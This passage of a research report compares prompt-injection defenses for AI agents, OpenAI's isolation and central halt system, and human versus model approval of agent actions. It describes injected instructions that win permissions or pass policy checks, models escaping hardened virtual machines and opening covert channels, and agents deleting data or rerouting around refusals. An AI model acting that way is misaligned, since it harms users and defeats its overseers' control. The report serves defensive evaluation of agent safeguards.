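different courses of action, as far as the planner's proposals and the executed calls show. The proof is machine-checked. With both budgets at zero, the attacker cannot change the course at all.

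The bound is much weaker at realistic budgets. A typical run on Trident's own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. A total of 24 bits allows about 17 million courses of action, and 36 bits allows about 69 billion. Even one bit can be enough to choose a harmful action if the policy permits that action. The budgets in the main experiments were too high to have an effect, so the results below come from hiding the text, checking the policy and asking the user.

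### Four defenses on the same tasks

*Trident* compares CaMeL, FIDES, Progent, its own system and an undefended agent on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a new benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, the agent must read untrusted content to decide part of what to do. The table gives results for GPT-4.1, with every approval request granted.

| Defense | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Cost per ReplanInject run |
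|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | $0.063 |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | $0.032 |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | $0.038 |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% | 35.4% | about $0.027 |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | $0.102 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, it blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the data the program needed.

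Other accounts of CaMeL are more favorable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls its cost "comparatively modest". Trident's designers also built ReplanInject, and they centered it on the kind of task that CaMeL handles worst. But only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way, so they could account for at most 21 of the 40 percentage points that CaMeL lost. In this comparison, a single refusal also ended the whole run.

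A system like CaMeL would be a poor fit for the maintenance agent, because nobody can write out the steps of an unknown repair before reading the log. It would suit a nightly report whose steps never change.

Trident let the agent complete more of its tasks, but at about eight times the cost of an undefended agent. A run took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Policy checks and tools together took under 6% of that time, and model calls took nearly all the rest.

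How much a defense helped also depended on the model. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defense, so on that benchmark a defense could only reduce the number of tasks it completed. Its task success rate without attacks fell from 86.6% to 79.4% with Trident and to 46.4% with CaMeL. This supports the view that better models make some restrictions unnecessary, although 12.9% of the ReplanInject attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 when it had no defense. The comparison excludes the newest models because their makers train them to resist this kind of attack, so it doesn't show how much a defense would help those models.

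*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's cost will fall as models get better at planning, and Trident's failures suggest that its cost would fall too. Trident's designers read 48 failed runs and found that only one failed because the planner needed hidden text. In 27, the planner had chosen the wrong record, value or tool.

### When a model writes the rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 draft AgentSpec rules from a few examples. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the coding test. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that nearly all the blocked tasks were hazardous but 29% of hazardous tasks were not blocked. Elsewhere it gives 95.56% as the share of hazards stopped, which contradicts the recall figure.

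Some of the rules the model wrote were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples. Another was much too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering plants. A model that drafted rules for the maintenance agent might similarly ban all deletion, and the agent could then never clear a full disk.

Attackers can also target a model that revises rules during a run. Progent's drafting model reads tool results when it updates a policy, so attackers can hide a request there for the permission they need. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such updates may loosen the limits by accident. The solver detects when an update widens the policy but cannot determine whether the task justifies it. When the system approved every update in the ReplanInject tests, 7.0%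 to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model.

Trident's policy-writing model never receives tool results or the planner's requests. An administrator writes the outer limits and a library of rule templates, and the model can narrow these for a task but never widen them. When a task needs something the policy doesn't cover, Trident asks the user.

Writing the outer limits by hand made little difference. When there was no attack, GPT-4.1 completed 60.7% of ReplanInject tasks with handwritten limits and 60.0% with generic limits that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change. With every request approved, successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8%.

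### Isolation at OpenAI

Isolation requires fewer rules, because a machine with no route to the internet cannot upload files. After a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI isolated some of the world's largest computing jobs.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August many of the company's jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to stricter environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In October, the company ended live internet access for its most advanced models during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the job stops automatically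 if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. They show that the strength of isolation also depends on what the agent inside can do.

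These measures delayed training. OpenAI changed its monitoring, isolation and procedures at around the same time, so this was not a controlled test.

### Thirty-five seconds

In November, OpenAI announced a central halt system for cases where isolation and other limits fail. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, links the system to an earlier alert that had not led to the expected stop.

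A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request if permission has been withdrawn. Stored copies of earlier permissions can delay this refusal by up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks, the software refuses every request, so research stops rather than continuing without the safeguard.

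The number of actions an agent can complete before the halt depends on more than those 35 seconds. Let $m$ be the number of agents in the job, $d$ the seconds between the first harmful action and the decision to stop, and $a$ the seconds per action. Then the job can complete about

$$N = m\,\frac{d+35}{a}$$

actions. The AgentSpec robot finished an average run in 9.8 seconds, and a typical plan had about five steps, so two seconds per action is a reasonable figure for a fast agent.

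| Agents | Time until someone or something decides to stop | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 17 |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 317 |
| 100 | None | 1,750 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 31,750 |

Faster detection would often help more than a faster halt. If detection takes ten minutes, cutting the halt time from 35 seconds to zero would reduce the number of actions by only about 6%.

Counting actions can also understate the damage. The deletion at PocketOS took a single request and nine seconds. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes was removing at least 400 a second, or 14,000 in 35 seconds. 凤凰网 says the system blocks further model output, so a script the agent has already started would need to be stopped separately. A central halt is useful against an agent that keeps misbehaving for minutes or hours, but it cannot replace a check before a destructive command.

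### Undoing what got through

Undo systems let the agent act at once and reverse the action later if it was wrong. They don't have to block any harmless work, but researchers have measured their benefits less than those of rule languages. Nowaczyk recommends transactions and compensating actions as design guidance, but doesn't test them in an experiment.

*APPA* (2026) searches for a permitted way to continue when its rules block a step, so one refusal does not have to end the run as it did in the CaMeL tests. It does not reverse effects outside the conversation, and leaves that to systems such as DeltaBox and Crab, which save the state of running programs so that software can restore it.

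An undo system helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the saved copy expires. Suppose people discover half of the remaining bad deletions every two days. They could then reverse half of the bad deletions if copies were kept for 48 hours, and more than 99% if copies were kept for 14 days, as in the maintenance agent's gate. The longer window requires storing each copy for twelve more days.

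### Whether limits make agents useless

The measured losses in task success range from almost none to nearly total. AgentSpec lowered its robot's success rate on safe tasks by four percentage points. On AgentDojo without attacks, Progent lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by about six points and raised that of the open model gpt-oss-120b by one point, which amounts to a single task. An agent whose plan was fixed in advance finished fewer than one in ten ReplanInject tasks. Some designs therefore make agents nearly useless for some work, but rules on ordinary tool calls do not.

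Even a good defense may reduce the total number of tasks an agent completes. On ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, the undefended agent completed about 86% of tasks without an attack and 20% with one. With Trident as its defense, the agent completed 61% without an attack and 54% with one. The defended agent would complete more tasks overall only if more than about 43% of runs contained an attack, far more than most companies would expect.

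Trident's value depends on the harm it prevents. Attacks succeeded in 68% of the undefended runs and in 4% of Trident's runs when the system granted every request. If a failed task costs \$50 and a successful attack costs \$100,000, Trident loses about \$12.65 of work per run and saves an average of \$64,000 per attempted attack. It therefore saves money overall if more than about one run in 5,000 contains an attack. An agent that reads email from strangers could easily exceed that rate. Attacks might be rarer than that for an agent that reads only the company's own logs, in which case a cheaper rule would make more sense.

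### What the guarantees cover

Several of these systems come with proofs that they enforce their rules, but not that the rules stop every attack. Trident, for example, guarantees that every call it executes passes the outer policy. One AgentDojo attack succeeded against it without breaking that guarantee or triggering a request for approval. The attack used a hidden instruction to visit a web page, which the policy allowed for any task.

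A policy check also cannot verify that a statement is true. If a forged invoice names a real vendor and a plausible amount, every field can pass the check. *Trident*'s scope excludes misleading summaries, which involve no tool call, and cases where the attacker persuades the user to approve something. *Trident* also doesn't limit what an action reveals. For example, an agent that accepts a meeting tells the sender when the user is free. Shi and colleagues also exclude harm that an agent can do with the permissions its task needs.

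No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident when the reviewer rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but the true success rate may not be zero. If the 1,080 attacked runs per model had been independent, a true rate of up to about 0.3% would be compatible with that result. The uncertainty is larger because the runs repeated 90 attack goals in different styles and so were not independent.

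### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the same real jobs with and without limits. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature on network and cloud operations up to August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change live systems. Most runs in the benchmarks also include planted attacks, whereas a company's agent will mostly face confusing instructions, stale data and its own mistakes.

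A company could make the comparison with its maintenance agent, using only jobs in which every change is reversible and randomly assigning them to two groups. In one group, the gate would enforce its rules. In the other, it would let every action through but record which ones it would have blocked, and engineers who hadn't seen that record would later judge whether each change was harmful. The company would count finished jobs, harmful changes, harmless actions blocked and hours of staff time in both groups.

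If the limits cut harmful changes from 1% of jobs to 0.1%, about 1,100 jobs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop of four percentage points in the share of jobs finished, like the one AgentSpec caused, would take about 2,000 jobs in each group. A large company could run that many backups in a few weeks. To test irreversible actions, it would have to use copies of its systems, because leaving half of its live databases unprotected would be irresponsible.

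## Does human approval keep agents stable?

Progent and Trident send some actions to a person for approval, so their results depend on how carefully that person reviews them. The tests simulated reviewers who approved everything and reviewers who checked carefully, and most real reviewers are probably somewhere in between.

The argument for approval is that a person can stop an error before it takes effect. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues call the person a "reliability backstop". They write that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. If a reviewer catches four out of five failures, the failure rate falls from 10% to 2%.

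Human approval can prevent only errors that show up in a request. A reviewer could have stopped the agent in the simulated company from renaming its account, but would have had nothing to refuse during the 81 turns it spent waiting. A refusal also may not return an agent to its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to do the same thing after a refusal. That helps only if the user objected to the method rather than the aim.

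There are two main arguments against relying on human approval. The first is that requests are frequent and mostly harmless, so people learn to approve them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. The second, which Bainbridge made about plant operators, is that people who seldom act lose the knowledge they need to intervene.

### When the automation fails

Decades of experiments support the second argument. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, led by Onnasch. The meta-analysis ranked systems by their degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does in gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It then compared performance when the automation worked with performance after it failed.

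With more automation, performance tended to be better in routine operation (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation) and worse after a failure (−0.34). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern was and can't be used to estimate the size of the losses.

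The loss after a failure seemed greatest when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing actions, though the correlation there, −0.90, comes from only two studies. If that boundary is real, human approval doesn't keep people on the safer side of it, because an engineer who approves the maintenance agent's commands is still letting the agent choose them.

A later experiment by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, partly supports the effect. In it, 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft that might collide, and for the other half it changed the aircraft's altitude itself. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as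 many as the other group.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no such loss among licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. The crews' situation awareness even improved with automation. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test their prediction, because a valve in the plant failed rather than the automation. They add that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.

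The reply is convincing about that experiment, but it leaves little evidence about experts doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Perrow that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, experiments on students are a poor guide to both nuclear plants and the maintenance agent's servers.

### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

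Many users stop reviewing individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. Another possible explanation is that people who like working this way are more likely to keep using the product.

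Independent evidence suggests that some of the change is inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

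Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any code. Even a careful reviewer would have to open the script to know what it does.

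### A dangerous command among routine ones

To directly measure how much attention people pay to permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic reports that the testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, in which a language model decides what to approve, blocked 89% of them.

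The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

A human check after the automatic one would have added little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. But they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and engineers guarding a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells auto mode.

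People did much better in an independent experiment with fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve or reject each action, and a second relied on a model to review them. The third wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences, such as spending money.

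The group that had to review every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, and the model blocked about 54%. Anthropic's testers caught a far smaller share than the group did. Bad actions made up more than a third of the requests the group reviewed, which may have kept people alert, whereas each tester saw only one in a whole session.

The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, even though it had an average of 10.9 requests to answer instead of 18. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Giving people fewer requests therefore doesn't guarantee that they will judge them better. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse.

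### Letting a model approve

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and reverse such edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

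A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged. If the second stage also flags it, the agent must find another way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
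| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

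An outside test found far more misses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets those kinds of action through unchecked. Among the actions the classifier did check and should have blocked, it missed 70%.

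BestHub notes that this doesn't contradict the 17%, because the two figures come from different sets of actions. Real requests are probably clearer than many of these scenarios, but an engineer who tells the maintenance agent to "free some space" is giving an instruction that is hard to interpret.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence, because different people choose the two modes, and auto mode would also look safer if more of its flags were false alarms.

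Willison, who proposed the two-model design, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reading 30 requests instead of 200

Suppose the maintenance agent makes 200 requests a day, of which 2 are harmful. One engineer reads all 200, spending five seconds on each, and catches a share $h$ of the harmful ones. Another spends the same total time on 30 requests that a filter has selected, or about 33 seconds on each. If the filter selects a share $f$ of the harmful requests, and the second engineer catches a share $c$ of those, the second arrangement is worse when

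$$f \cdot c < h.$$

The table shows the smallest $f$ at which the second arrangement does as well as the first. The catch rates for hasty reading come from Anthropic's testers after 50 requests, the same testers overall, and Yan's participants who approved every action.

| Caught by hasty reading ($h$) | Filter must select, if careful reading catches 80% | If careful reading catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
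| 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 13.6% | 17% | 27% |
| 60% | 75% | Cannot match it |

Almost any filter is an improvement if hasty readers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, because even 30 requests chosen at random would include 15% of the harmful ones. But if they perform as well as Yan's participants, only a good filter would be an improvement.

Suppose a filter selects which requests a careful reader sees, and the reader catches 80% of the harmful ones among them. If the filter misses 17% of harmful requests, the filter and reader together catch 66%, so a hasty reader of all 200 requests would have to catch more than 66% to do better. If the filter misses 81%, as auto mode did in the outside test, the filter and careful reader together catch 15%, and even a fairly inattentive reader of all 200 could do better.

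The engineer could also replace auto mode's second stage. At Anthropic's rates, the first stage would flag about 19 of the 200 requests, including 93% of the harmful ones. The engineer would have to catch 89% of those harmful requests to match the 83% that the two automatic stages catch together.

A filter can also miss the same kind of action every time. If it never flags deletions that follow a link out of the test folder, the company will miss all of them, while even a hasty human reviewer will eventually notice one.

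### Approving plans, irreversible actions and samples

The engineer could approve one plan instead of 200 commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example of this approach. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. Approving a plan involves the engineer in choosing what to do, which might help when the agent fails. But a good plan, such as "remove the old exports", can still lead to a command that deletes the March archive, so a gate has to check the commands as well.

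Asking only about irreversible actions would cut the number of requests further. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, which would be fewer than two of the 200. A language model made that estimate from individual tool calls, with little information about the systems behind them. Software that sorts requests this way could also misjudge what an action can do, as Crane did with the Railway token.

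Isolating an agent can also reduce how often it needs to ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, which would leave 32 of the 200 requests.

Reviewing a random sample of actions after they run causes no delay, but it protects the company only from actions it can still undo. If the engineer reads 20 of the day's 200 actions, the sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two harmful ones. Over 20 working days, the samples would include about 4 of the 40 harmful actions. Sampling misses too many harmful actions to be good protection, but it gives the company a rough idea of how often the agent goes wrong.

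Sampling is a slower way to find out what a filter misses. Suppose the engineer also reads, each day, 5 of the 170 requests that the filter did not select. If the filter misses 17% of harmful requests, the sample will include a missed one about every 100 days, or about every 21 days if the filter misses 81%. A company can discover within weeks that a filter is very bad, but it needs planted test cases to measure how much a good filter misses.

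### Asking when unsure

An agent that could predict when it was likely to be wrong could choose the 30 requests itself. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it, but Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Recognizing that a task is hard is also easier than recognizing a particular mistake.

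The Princeton discrimination scores for GAIA measure how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. They allow a rough estimate of how many harmful requests an agent would catch by asking about the 30 it is least sure of, if its confidence in harmless and harmful requests follows two bell curves of equal width. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 0.77, those 30 would include about 50% of the harmful requests. At Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.57, they would include about 21%, hardly better than a random choice. The scores describe confidence in finished answers, so confidence in single commands could be a better or worse guide.

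By this estimate, the questions an agent asks when it is unsure should supplement a filter rather than replace it. The PocketOS agent, for instance, acted on a wrong guess without asking. An agent is least likely to ask about the errors it is confident in, so irreversible actions need a rule that applies no matter how confident the agent is.

### A field experiment

None of these studies compares ways of supervising the same agent among engineers responsible for real systems. A large company could do this by randomly assigning its engineers to four groups for three months. The first group would approve every action, the second would approve only actions selected by a filter, the third would approve plans, and the fourth would let the agent run and review a sample of its actions afterward. All four would have the same gate for irreversible actions, to protect live data.

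About once a week, the software would add a harmful request to each engineer's normal work and block it from running. In the plan group, the request would be either a harmful step in a plan or a command that departed from an approved plan. Engineers would know that such tests happened but not when. For each arrangement, the company would count the planted requests that were stopped or found in time to undo, the real harmful changes, the finished jobs and the hours of staff time.

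Telling a 60% catch rate from a 66% one would require about 1,000 planted requests per group. With 100 engineers per group, that would take ten weeks, or somewhat longer because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Planting requests more often would be quicker, but it would make harmful requests more common than normal, which might make engineers more alert.

After three months, the company would switch the agent off without warning and give every engineer the same broken copy of a system to repair by hand. If engineers who had approved every action were no faster than those who had only read samples, approval would not be preserving the knowledge they need to take over. Testing everyone on a similar repair before the experiment would show whether any group had lost skill.
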